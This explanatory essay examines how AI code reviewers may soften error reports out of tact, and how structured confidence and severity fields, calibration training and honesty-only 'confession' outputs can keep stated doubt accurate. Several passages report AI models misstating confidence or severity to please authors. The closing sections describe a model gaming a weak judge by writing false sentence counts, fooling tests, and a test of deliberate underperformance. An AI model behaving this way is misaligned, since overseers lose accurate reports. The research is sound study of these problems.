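OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI organised the new version around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

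Three of the values described in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) bear directly on a softened error report. Honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. A reviewer who feigns doubt about a bug or hides real doubt fails that standard. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is hard to reconcile with giving them a false estimate to protect their feelings. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms, which gives a model a reason to be courteous, but it also includes doing work that people can rely on.

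*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning in the new Spec against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" or privately decides what someone really wants. The first part counts against a polite "might" meant to please the programmer now, and the second against one used because the model has decided on the programmer's behalf that the truth would be too upsetting. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026, in German) reports that, under the Spec's new section on human oversight, the model should also make errors and risks visible.

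Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI's revised rulebook drops most style rules, and KIberblick adds that style should now depend more on what users prefer. Following the user's preference is reasonable when the user is the only reader. But a programmer may ask for a gentle review that someone else will use to decide whether to release the code. The report can be as friendly as the programmer likes, but the other reader still needs to know how likely the bug is.

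In the early 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" were user-level rules, while "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Users can explicitly override user-level rules, but context alone can override a guideline. A request to "keep it upbeat" might therefore have been enough to remove a warranted expression of doubt.

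Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's new Spec similar in substance to the old one but objects to the removal of material on kindness, loving humanity and curiosity. OpenAI described the change as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz argues that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. In an error report, warm wording is a matter of style, but noticing that a frightened beginner needs more explanation than a senior engineer takes concern for the reader, and that concern can make the report more useful.

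In the introduction to *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its Claude models to be exceptionally helpful while also being "honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world", and to avoid deceptive actions. It compares this to a person who has good values and is also extremely good at their job. A colleague like that would not pretend to doubt a bug or humiliate the person who wrote it.

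Neither approach guarantees how a model will behave with an anxious programmer. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

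## Report formats that state confidence and severity separately

A developer who can't rely on a model to hedge well can change the report form it fills in. If the form has separate fields for the claim, its likelihood and its harm, the reviewer no longer needs words like "might" or "small" to convey likelihood and harm. The table shows the loop finding in this format, first from a reviewer that can see how the code sets `n` and then from one that can't.

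| Field | `n` is visible | `n` is not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The loop on line 40 reads one element past the end of the list. | The loop on line 40 reads one element past the end of the list. |
| Evidence | The loop starts at 0 and runs while `i <= n`. Line 31 sets `n` to the list's length. | The loop starts at 0 and runs while `i <= n`. The files provided don't define `n`. |
| Triggering conditions | Every call, even with an empty list | Every call if `n` is the length, none if it is the last index |
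| Confidence | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Severity if real | High: users get wrong totals | High: users get wrong totals |
| What would change the verdict | A check that stops the loop before its last pass | The definition of `n` |

The claim is the same in both columns and contains no hedge. All the doubt is in the confidence field, and the evidence field gives the reason for it. The accompanying message can include thanks for the careful tests and the request "Could you change `<=` to `<`?"

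Separate fields also distinguish meanings that "may" leaves ambiguous in prose. "The loop may crash the server" could mean that the reviewer is unsure whether the bug exists, that only some inputs cause a crash, or that a crash is the worst of several outcomes. The record puts these under confidence, triggering conditions and severity, respectively. A bug that occurs once in a thousand runs can therefore have a confidence of 0.99, because confidence measures how sure the reviewer is that the bug exists, not how often it occurs.

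The last field records how easily someone could settle the question. Two findings might both have a confidence of 0.60, one because the reviewer hasn't seen one particular line of code and the other because a day of testing gave mixed results. An overseer can resolve the first in a minute and should probably do so before investigating the second.

### Scores and levels in current reviewers

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a review mode with most of these fields. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, each finding has a short title, a paragraph explaining the problem, a location, a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a priority. Priorities run from P0 ("Drop everything to fix") to P3 ("Nice to have"). Comments should describe the scenario in which the bug arises, use a matter-of-fact tone and avoid excessive flattery. In the examples, a database query that accepts unchecked user input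 is a P1 with a confidence of 0.95, and a missing error check is a P2 with 0.85.

In the second example, a failed request would leave an error unhandled, "potentially crashing the application". Whether it crashes depends on what the rest of the program does with the error, while the 0.85 is the confidence that the check is missing. Without the score, a reader could easily mistake "potentially" for doubt that the bug exists.

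Priority is a judgement about when to fix something, so it isn't quite the same as severity. A severe bug in a feature that launches next year can wait. A reviewer might also lower the priority of a severe bug because it doubts the bug is real. If the overseer then multiplied priority by confidence, they would count that doubt twice.

Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *PROBE*. They asked coding agents to search 20 open-source projects for bugs and to treat severity and confidence as "independent axes". Severity depends only on the harm the bug would cause if it were real. Confidence depends on what the agent has checked, as the table shows for the loop.

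| Confidence | What the agent has established | The loop |
|---|---|---|
| High | What triggers the bug, and that no obvious safeguard prevents it | `n` is the length, and nothing stops the loop early |
| Medium | A plausible trigger, with at least one unverified step | The loop overruns if `n` is the length, but its definition isn't visible |
| Low | A resemblance to a known kind of bug, or something that looks wrong | Programmers often write `<=` where they need `<` |

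An agent that has traced the bug but marks it "medium" to be kind breaks an explicit rule, and anyone who reads the evidence can see that. Decimal scores have no such rule, so nobody can tell from the evidence alone whether 0.6 should have been 0.8. However, the three levels don't correspond to probabilities. An overseer can learn how often "medium" findings are real only by checking a number of them, and PROBE's main results don't break findings down by confidence level.

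Agents should report doubtful findings at low confidence instead of leaving them out, because a separate set of models will check them. Those models should likewise express uncertainty in the confidence field. Both rules are meant to keep doubt from changing the verdict.

Anthropic has two code reviewers with different report formats. One, the plugin described in Anthropic's *Code Review*, runs five agents, scores each finding from 0 to 100 for confidence, and by default posts only those that score at least 80. According to an unofficial copy of Anthropic's README for the plugin, 50 means "moderately confident, real but minor" and 75 means "highly confident, real and important". The score therefore combines confidence with importance. A reviewer might give 50 both to a trivial bug it is sure of and to a serious bug it is only half sure of, although an overseer would want to treat them very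 differently.

The README defines only five scores, 25 points apart. If the scoring agent uses just those five, a threshold of 80 removes everything below 100, including findings the agent is highly confident are real and important.

Anthropic's managed service tries to resolve doubt before posting a finding. According to the *Code Review* documentation, several agents look for different kinds of bug, and a verification step then checks each candidate against how the code behaves. The service ranks the remaining findings by severity and tags each one "Important", "Nit" or "Pre-existing". "Pre-existing" means the bug was there before the current change, so it could apply to a bug of any severity. The tags don't include a confidence score, but the reader can expand a section that explains how the service verified the bug.

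If verification works well, a confidence score would add little, because nearly every posted finding would be close to certain. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers at the company marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. The true error rate could be higher, since engineers may ignore a wrong finding without marking it.

CodeRabbit, a commercial AI code reviewer, begins many of its comments with a category. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found four categories in its past comments and deliberately did not rank them by severity: potential issue, refactor suggestion, nitpick and verification. A refactor suggestion proposes a better structure for code that already works, and a verification comment is a request to check an assumption, so neither is a milder form of the other. CodeRabbit uses "potential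 issue" for suspected bugs generally, so the apparent hedge in "potential" doesn't indicate how likely any particular bug is.

Treating the categories as a severity scale could mislead people. Refactor suggestions made up 35.0% of CodeRabbit's categorised comments on code by Claude Code and 10.5% of those on code by GitHub's Copilot. Someone who ranked refactoring between bugs and nitpicks might conclude that one agent's mistakes were more serious. But the comments were about structure, and the agents may have had different tasks. CodeRabbit now lists severity separately from comment type, and its full severity scale has five levels, from "Critical" to "Info".

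### When a finding is worth posting

A reviewer with a confidence score for each finding still has to decide which findings to post. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI approached this for Codex. They reasoned that people will stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so they accepted catching slightly fewer bugs in exchange for more reliable comments. They want the reviewer to favour findings with a high value of

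$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

The first term is the expected benefit of catching the bug. The second is the effort the reader spends checking the comment, whether or not the bug is real. The third is the expected damage from a false alarm, which might include wasted work and lost trust. Some correct comments still aren't worth posting, such as one about a typo in someone's personal research notebook.

Trębacz and colleagues present this as an aim and don't give values for the costs. As an illustration, suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does damage worth another 20. With *S* also measured in minutes, the comment is worth posting when

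$$p > \frac{10 + 20}{S + 20}$$

The table applies this to the reviewer that is 60% sure of the overrun.

| Where the loop runs | Minutes saved if the bug is real | Confidence needed to post | Value of posting at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A throwaway script | 20 | 75% | −6 minutes |
| A monthly sales report | 100 | 25% | 42 minutes |
| A server that holds passwords | 2,980 | 1% | 1,770 minutes |

The confidence needed to report a bug falls steeply as the harm grows, so no single threshold suits every bug. Under these assumptions, a threshold of 80% is right only when catching the bug would save about 18 minutes, and it would hide the finding on the password server, where confidence is 60%.

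Tact can also change the inputs to this calculation. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of the overrun in the sales report, so posting the comment is worth 84 minutes. If the reviewer lowers its confidence to 50% to be gentle, the value falls to 30 minutes, and the comment still appears. But if it also rates the bug as minor, worth only 20 minutes, the value falls to −10 and the comment is not posted. In a prose review, the author would at least read that there "might be a small issue", but a structured review could omit the finding entirely.

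The formula doesn't account for the feelings of an author whose code really is wrong. A company that wanted to include them could subtract a few minutes for discomfort. That would be better than letting the reviewer adjust its confidence, because the stated confidence would still be the reviewer's actual estimate, and everyone could see how much weight the company gives to tact.

OpenAI's deployment figures suggest that many people find the reviewer's comments useful. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the comments, and more than 80% of reactions to them were positive. In a separate comparison, comments led to a code change 53% of the time when a person had written the change under review, and 46% of the time when Codex had written the whole change.

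These results don't show whether tone mattered, because OpenAI didn't compare matter-of-fact comments with warmer ones. The reviewer's accuracy, its access to the whole codebase and its filtering out of weak findings could each explain the figures. An author may also change code when the reported bug wasn't real, or leave a real bug alone because fixing it isn't worth the effort. The reactions come only from people who chose to react, so they may not be representative.

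### What developers complain about

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. About 1,000 to 1,200 of them answered each question about problems with AI review. The table shows how many encountered each problem at least half the time.

| Problem with AI review comments | Share of developers |
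|---|---|
| They missed important issues | 54% |
| They were too long or complex | 53% |
| They nitpicked | 42% |
| There were too many | 39% |
| They were inaccurate | 35% |
| They were hard or slow to verify | 28% |
| They frustrated the author of the code | 19% |

Separate fields could help with several of these problems. A reader can filter out nitpicks by severity and verify a comment faster if it states the evidence and the triggering conditions. But a record with six fields is longer than a sentence, and more than half of the developers already found comments too long. One solution is to show the claim, confidence and severity, and let the reader expand the rest, as Anthropic's managed service does with its reasoning.

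Complaints about missed issues and excessive comments are hard to address together, because a higher threshold for commenting reduces the number of comments but makes the reviewer miss more issues. CodeRabbit's "Quiet" setting avoids some of this conflict by posting only high-impact critical and major issues as separate comments. It places everything else in collapsed sections of a summary, where a developer who has time can still find the lesser or more doubtful issues.

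None of the reported problems concerns hedging, so the survey can't show whether developers mind when a comment sounds unsure. To make the reviewer more precise, 34% had adjusted the tone of their prompts, and 26% had told it to change the length, tone or format of its comments. The second strategy ranked near the bottom for helpfulness. Newman and colleagues estimate a 1% chance that a developer would rank it first, compared with 20% for using several agents or several passes.

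Code authors may also need less tact from reviewers than they used to. Of 322 developers asked, 31% agreed that authors now take comments on their code less personally, 12% disagreed, and the rest chose neither. Some interviewees said they felt freer to nitpick or to stop worrying about tone, since the author's AI agent often handles the comments.

### Fixed vocabularies in intelligence and radiology

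Other professions that report uncertain findings have tried to standardize what their words mean. US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in its current form in 2015. The directive assigns a percentage range to each of seven levels of likelihood. For example, "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%.

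The directive also distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement, which depends on the quality of the evidence. Analysts must not combine the two in one sentence, because readers could confuse "high confidence" with "high probability". In the loop record, the evidence field and the field for what would change the verdict cover confidence in this sense.

An error report that uses words for confidence should print the number beside the word in every finding, because publishing a list of definitions isn't enough to make readers use them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements containing the directive's terms and compared their interpretations with the official ranges. People who saw no definitions matched the ranges 32% of the time on average, and those who could open a table of definitions or hover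 over the word did not do substantially better. Those who saw the numbers in brackets after each term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", matched them 66% of the time. Even with the numbers printed, about a third of readings may miss the intended range.

Radiologists who read mammograms use BI-RADS, a reporting system from the American College of Radiology. "Probably benign" means a chance of cancer of no more than 2%, "suspicious" means more than 2% but less than 95%, and "highly suggestive of malignancy" means at least 95%. The system also links each category to an action. Radiologists generally recommend a biopsy for a suspicious finding, even if the chance of cancer is only 3%, because missing a cancer is much worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. A code reviewer with a fixed confidence threshold of 80% would leave out a finding this unlikely, however serious it was.

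### Where separate fields fail

#### Scores that don't match the outcomes

A model can produce a precise-looking score such as 0.95 without any good basis. The Mintlify documentation tells readers to treat scores of 0.9 or more as "almost certainly a real issue". That advice holds only if about 90% or more of such findings are real, which a team can check on a sample. If only 70 out of 100 findings with a score of 0.9 are real, the overseer can read later scores of 0.9 as 0.7.

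This correction assumes that the reviewer makes the same mistake with everyone. If it scores the same bug 0.9 for a calm author and 0.7 for an anxious one, as in the test proposed earlier, a single correction will be wrong for both. The overseer would need to know who the author was and how much the reviewer had lowered the score.

Teams also need to decide what counts as a correct finding. In Paina and colleagues' study, a panel of AI judges confirmed that 85% of the agents' findings were real bugs. A human grader agreed with the panel on 93% of the findings that both could decide. But at most 8.1% of any agent's findings matched a bug that the projects' maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. A reviewer with an average confidence of 0.85 would therefore look well calibrated by the panel's standard but far too confident by the maintainers'. The maintainers' fixes are too strict a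 test of whether a bug is real, since even a perfect bug finder would have matched them only an estimated 26–47% of the time.

Wrong calculations and comparisons, such as `<=` in place of `<`, made up 18.5% of the agents' findings but only 9.9% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. A reviewer can correctly report such a bug, and the maintainers may still never fix it. The confidence field should therefore cover only whether the bug is real, and the severity field should cover whether it matters.

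General warnings about overconfidence may not help much. Paina and colleagues told agents that if they marked most of their findings "high", they were "almost certainly over-confident". But the panel confirmed 89–95% of the findings from six of the nine models it checked, and 64–73% from the other three. The same warning could help some models judge their own reliability more accurately but make others too cautious.

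Two other methods look more promising. Trębacz and colleagues found that giving their reviewer more computation mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. A developer can also run the reviewer several times and count how often it reports the same bug. When Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times, 7.0% of the findings in an average run matched a bug that maintainers fixed, compared with 10.5% of the findings that appeared in all ten runs. Tact could not easily distort this count if the reviewer knew nothing about the author. Developers can also train models to give calibrated scores.

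#### Thresholds that hide grave but uncertain findings

A buffer overrun that has a 40% chance of exposing passwords deserves attention, but a reviewer that posts only findings with more than 80% confidence will leave it out. The author then can't tell whether the reviewer found nothing or withheld something alarming. If the reviewer had posted a hedged comment instead, an overseer might have ignored it but would at least have had the chance to read it.

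Vendors' own examples encourage teams to ask only for findings that are both severe and certain. Trębacz and colleagues mention a setting that makes the reviewer "only output the most critical and certain breaking issues". Anthropic suggests that teams might want comments on some folders "only if near-certain and severe". Such instructions exclude serious but uncertain findings, which most need a person's judgement. That may be sensible for a folder of minor scripts, but a team responsible for the password server would do better to ask for findings that are either near-certain or severe.

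Anthropic also lets developers choose how much doubt to accept when they review code on their own machines. At low and medium effort, the review command reports only its highest-confidence findings, while at higher levels it may include less certain ones. If the developer doesn't specify a level, the command reuses the last one they typed, even from an earlier session. It displays a notice, but a developer who misses it could review critical code with a setting chosen for something trivial.

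Reviewers can filter comments without hiding that they did. A summary might read "3 more possible bugs below 80% confidence, 1 of them critical if real", with a link to the details. This adds one line to the review and lets the overseer decide whether to look into them.

#### Prose that contradicts the number

A reviewer may put 0.95 in the confidence field and still write, "It could be worth giving the loop another look." An overseer who reads the score will treat the bug as nearly certain, while one who reads only the comment may skip it. The opposite can also happen, because a record's title states the claim flatly even when the confidence is 0.60. Someone who sees only the title in a list of findings may then take a doubtful bug for a definite one. Putting the score in the title would prevent this.

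One way to check the explanation is to hide the score, have another model or a few people estimate the reviewer's confidence from the explanation alone, and flag any finding where their estimate differs from the score by more than, say, 0.2. This is better than banning words like "might", because some of them describe conditions, like "potentially" in the Codex example, and a ban would miss vague phrases that contain no word of doubt. The reviewer can then rewrite the explanation of a flagged finding to match the evidence. Changing the score to match the wording would let politeness distort the score.

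#### Severity lowered out of tact

A reviewer that can't hedge a claim can still soften it by calling the bug minor. This matters most where severity determines which findings people see. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, Codex flags only P0 and P1 issues in GitHub, so a reviewer that lowered a P1 to a P2 to avoid alarming someone would remove the finding from the review. At Anthropic, the managed service once flagged a routine-looking one-line change as critical because it would have broken the login system for a live service. The engineer later said they wouldn't have caught it. If the comment had been tagged "Nit", they might have merged the change without reading further.

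Existing instructions mostly guard against overstating severity. The Codex guidelines tell the reviewer not to exaggerate severity but don't mention understating it. Paina and colleagues told agents to choose the lower of two adjacent levels when unsure, since a validator could raise the rating later. That is reasonable when a validator checks every finding, but without one, the rule pushes severity ratings down, as tact does.

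In May, GitHub (2026) added "High", "Medium" and "Low" severity labels to Copilot's review comments. These help readers sort the comments, but a tactful reviewer could still choose a low label as easily as a soft word. GitHub's Code Quality tool instead bases severity on the rule that detected the problem. Tact can't affect that rating, but neither can context, so a buffer overrun might get the same level in a throwaway script as on a server that holds passwords.

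A compromise is to have a second model rate the severity. It would receive the claim, the triggering conditions and the program's purpose, but not the author's name, rank or state of mind. It could then distinguish the script from the server without adjusting its rating to spare the author's feelings.

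## Training models to be courteous without lowering stated confidence

A separate confidence field doesn't help if training has taught the reviewer to put too low a number in it. This can happen even when the developer rewards accurate confidence, if another part of the reward favours a gentle tone.

Suppose a reviewer states confidence *c* that an error is real, and let *y* be 1 if the error is real and 0 if it isn't. The Brier score, a standard way to grade probabilities, gives a reward of −(*c* − *y*)². If the true probability of the error is *p*, the average reward is

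$$-p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2$$

This is highest when *c* equals *p*, so honesty pays. Now suppose the developer adds a tone reward from a scorer that gives lower marks to more confident criticism. The tone reward falls by *k* for each unit of confidence and has weight *w* in the total, which becomes

$$-p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 - wkc$$

The slope of this total with respect to *c* is 2*p* − 2*c* − *wk*. Setting it to zero gives the best confidence to state:

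$$c^* = p - \frac{wk}{2}$$

With *p* = 0.9 and *wk* = 0.4, the reviewer's total reward is highest when it reports 0.7. Compared with reporting 0.9, this lowers the Brier reward by 0.04 and raises the tone reward by 0.08.

More training won't close this gap, because 0.7 maximises the combined reward. A smaller weight on tone narrows the gap but doesn't remove it. An overseer could add 0.2 back if *k* were the same for every finding, but a scorer trained on people's reactions might penalise confidence more when the bug is severe or the author is upset. Confidence also can't go below zero, so every finding with a true probability of 0.2 or less would get a 0, and no correction could recover the differences between them.

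Real scorers might push confidence in either direction. *ELEPHANT* compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice and found significantly more indirect language and emotional validation in the preferred ones. That suggests *k* is positive, at least for advice. But the reward model that Zhou and colleagues studied penalised expressions of uncertainty, which would make *k* negative. With *wk* = −0.4, a reviewer that is 60% sure would report 80%.

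To avoid both errors, the tone score must not depend on the stated confidence. Hiding the number isn't enough if the claim still contains words like "might" or "definitely". A developer could remove the claim and its fields, and give the scorer only the thanks and the request. Or the developer could give it the whole report, after checking that its scores stay the same when only the confidence changes.

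The tone scorer shouldn't see how many findings there are, or the reviewer could get a better score by leaving some out. The Brier score adds to this incentive because, as a reward, it is never above zero, so a reviewer that reports nothing gets a perfect total. The developer would need to grade the reviewer on a fixed list of possible errors, or reward it for each real error it reports.

### Matching hedges to internal confidence

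Researchers have made the most progress on training models to hedge when they are unsure. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a measure of success that later work adopted. For each claim, they compare two numbers. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging by its wording. Confidence is how consistently the model makes the claim, which they estimated by asking the same question 20 more times and counting the answers that didn't contradict it. For a single claim,

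$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |\text{decisiveness} - \text{confidence}|$$

Suppose a model reviewer's claim that a loop overruns is consistent with 19 of 20 repeated runs, but its comment sounds only 50% sure. The comment's faithfulness is 1 − |0.50 − 0.95|, or 0.55. The measure penalises a polite "might" as much as unfounded certainty. Because a model can repeat the same mistake in all 20 runs, a high score doesn't show that the claim is true.

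Yona and colleagues gave each level of confidence equal weight when averaging these scores, so a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, five Gemini and GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Prompts that asked for hedges raised the best score to 0.70, but most scores stayed below 0.6.

Training worked better than prompting. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) built their training data from the model's own answers.

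1. They asked the model 5,654 trivia questions, ten times each.
2. They measured how well each answer agreed with the other answers to the same question.
3. They added a hedge to match, such as "possible" for agreement of 40–55% or "very likely" for 80–90%.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the hedged answers.

The table shows average faithfulness on new trivia questions.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | After training |
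|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The largest model did almost as well on two other sets of questions, and its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. To get these results, a second model had worked the hedge into each training sentence. Adding a separate phrase such as "It is possible" at the end worked less well, with scores from 0.59 to 0.73.

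A developer could apply this method to the repeated code reviews described earlier by training the reviewer to state confidence that matches how often it reports each finding. If those runs included information about the code's author, the reviewer might omit a finding to be polite, and the omission would be counted as doubt about the finding.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 and three other commercial models word the correct answer to each question at five levels of confidence, from a flat statement to a refusal to commit. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the sentences whose confidence level matched how consistently the model answered that question. They used 40 sentences for each of 200 questions, or 8,000 examples.

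| Qwen3-8B | Calibration error, NQ-Open | AUC, NQ-Open | Calibration error, SimpleQA | AUC, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Prompt asking for hedges | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| After training, ordinary prompt | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

Training helped a lot on NQ-Open. On SimpleQA, a harder test, it helped only a little, and asking the untrained model to hedge worked better. This is surprising because the training questions came from SimpleQA. Asking the trained model to hedge might have improved its results further, but the comparison doesn't include that combination.

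In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) trained models to hedge according to the models' own confidence. The resulting hedges were well calibrated, "particularly for single-claim answers", but an error report may contain dozens of claims, each needing its own level of confidence.

A developer can also correct the hedges after the model has written its answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method that does this and consistently outperforms prompting. Its results depend on a good estimate of the model's confidence, and the most reliable estimate tested required several runs. In an error report, such a method could replace a tactful "might" with wording that fits the evidence, provided that politeness had not affected the confidence estimate.

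All of these methods tie a model's hedges to its doubt, which is what an overseer needs. But none of the experiments then asked the model to be kind, so they don't show whether its hedges would still track its doubt when it had a social reason to hedge.

### Matching the tone to the task

Shi and colleagues tried to teach models when to be warm. They made a second version of the 4,803 warm answers described earlier, matching the tone to the kind of question. Answers about mathematics, logic and law were direct, and answers to users seeking agreement were firm. Medical and safety answers were professional, and only answers giving emotional support were warm. They then fine-tuned the same three models on this version.

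The table shows how the models with matched tones changed from the originals, in percentage points.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | −8 | +20 | −6 |
| Not siding with the user | +5.9 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| Safe replies | +8 | −8 | −3 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | −11 | −3 | +1 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | +1 | +3 | −4 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −3 | −4 | 0 |
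| Medicine (MedQA) | −4 | −2 | −4 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that matching the tone improves honesty and resistance to sycophancy. Models trained with matched tones were 7 to 29 points more honest than those trained to be uniformly warm, but only Qwen became more honest than its original version. All three models resisted the user's opinion slightly more often, but even the best of them still sided with the user about 90% of the time.

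Llama's loss on code is a warning for anyone training a code reviewer this way. Shi and colleagues list categories that cover almost the whole dataset, and none of them is programming. The loss may be partly due to chance, since the test has only 164 problems and Llama gained 7 points after uniformly warm training. A developer should still include code in the training data and check that the model hasn't become worse at coding.

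Matching the tone also made the models less warm than uniform training did. Shi and colleagues scored the original, warm and matched versions of each model on six measures of empathy, and the warm version came first in 17 of 18 comparisons. For Qwen, matching the tone lowered five of the six scores.

A larger problem for error reports is that each training answer had a single tone, determined by its source dataset. A review for a distressed programmer needs to be both plain in its claim and kind. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that real requests mix such needs and suggest choosing the tone for each request.

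One study tested how users' emotions affect answers to factual questions by adding expressions of sadness, anger, happiness or desperation to 1,664 questions. It gave these to original and fine-tuned versions of Llama and DeepSeek. Coding scores changed by −3 to +7 points. Honesty scores on MASK rose by 5 to 24 points in all six versions, while medical reasoning got worse in five. Emotional users therefore don't always make a model less honest, although the study didn't measure how confident the models sounded.

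### Keeping the verdict and changing the tone

A more direct way to teach a model that courtesy and confidence are independent is to train it on every combination of the two, like the four comments about the loop in the opening table. In a large dataset built this way, a comment's tone would not predict its confidence. A model that learned this pattern should not sound less sure when asked to be kind.

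Researchers have built parts of such a dataset. Tao and colleagues kept the answer the same and varied the confidence. Ibrahim and colleagues varied the tone with warm and cold rewrites meant to keep the content, but trained each model on only one tone. Shi and colleagues wrote pairs of answers with similar content, one empathetic and one not, but used them only to test automatic measures of empathy.

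That test is still useful for choosing a tone scorer. On questions with checkable answers, a small classifier agreed with people about which answer was more empathetic 87.5% of the time, while an older measure of warmth agreed only 44% of the time, worse than guessing. So a scorer can detect tone when the content barely changes. The derivation also requires the score to stay the same when only the confidence changes. A developer could check this by scoring the same courteous comment with confidences of 0.6 and 0.95.

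### Steering internal features

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it, using a method called activation steering. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers compare the average activations for two kinds of example to find a direction that distinguishes them. Adding that direction to the activations while the model runs pushes the model towards one kind of behaviour.

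Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, used steering to make a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, less sycophantic. The model had to choose between two prewritten replies to a user, one that reasoned independently and one that flattered or gave way. Steering raised its accuracy from 67% to 76% but changed the kinds of mistakes it made. The numbers below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

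| Why the model chose the wrong reply | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reassurance | 7 | 2 |
| Cautious wording that avoids disagreement | 4 | 7 |
| Smoother tone | 3 | 2 |
| Polished style | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 11 |

The cautious replies, which Pandey and colleagues call "hedged sycophancy", are the closest to a softened error report. They were the only kind of mistake that became more common, though the numbers are very small. The two columns also seem to come from different sets of 45 prompts, so the prompts may explain some of the difference. The model never wrote its own replies, so the experiment can't show whether steering would change how it words a criticism. Still, the result suggests that a developer could remove the flattery from a reviewer and leave the vague hedges in place.

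To remove only polite hedges, a developer would need a direction in the model's activations for tact that is separate from the one for doubt. Some related features seem to be separate. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which agreeing with a user's mistake and flattering the user had independent directions. Tao and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Ji and colleagues that treats verbal uncertainty as a direction. Neither result shows that a tactful "might" differs internally from a doubtful one. Researchers could check by comparing a model's activations when it writes "might" to an anxious author about an obvious bug and when it writes "might" about a bug it can't confirm. If the activations look the same, steering the model away from "might" would remove honest doubt as well.

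Another method retrains only a small part of the model. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) reports tuning just the attention heads linked to sycophancy. Attention heads are the components that move information between words. In the training conversations, the model kept correct answers when challenged, and apologised for wrong ones and corrected them. This reduced sycophancy more than retraining the whole model on the same data, and had few side effects.

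### A separate report that earns reward only for honesty

OpenAI has tried to train honesty separately from every other goal by giving it its own output. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to write a second report, or "confession", after its main answer. In it, the model lists what a good answer should have done, states whether its answer did it, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps the reward for its main answer even if it confesses to cheating.

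Barak and colleagues expect honesty to be the easiest way to earn this reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so fooling them has the higher expected reward. Afterwards, the model can explain exactly how it fooled the tests, and the judge can check that admission far more easily than it could find the fault unaided. Confessing therefore earns more reward than denying, as long as the judge is more likely to accept a true confession than a false denial.

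Researchers tested this idea with a deliberately weak judge. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge became worse at noticing such failures in the main answers, but the accuracy of the model's confessions rose toward 100%, even though the same judge graded them.

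A later analysis of a newer training run tested for several kinds of bad behaviour. Training made the model much more likely to admit when it had broken a specific requirement, where previously it might have said only that it was unsure. The exception was a test of whether models deliberately underperform to avoid restrictions on their use. Most of the apparent failures on that test were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not admit its motive.

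A code reviewer could likewise write a friendly review for the author and a separate confession for the overseer. The tone reward would not apply to the confession. The reviewer might confess, "I wrote that the loop might overrun, but line 31 shows that it does."

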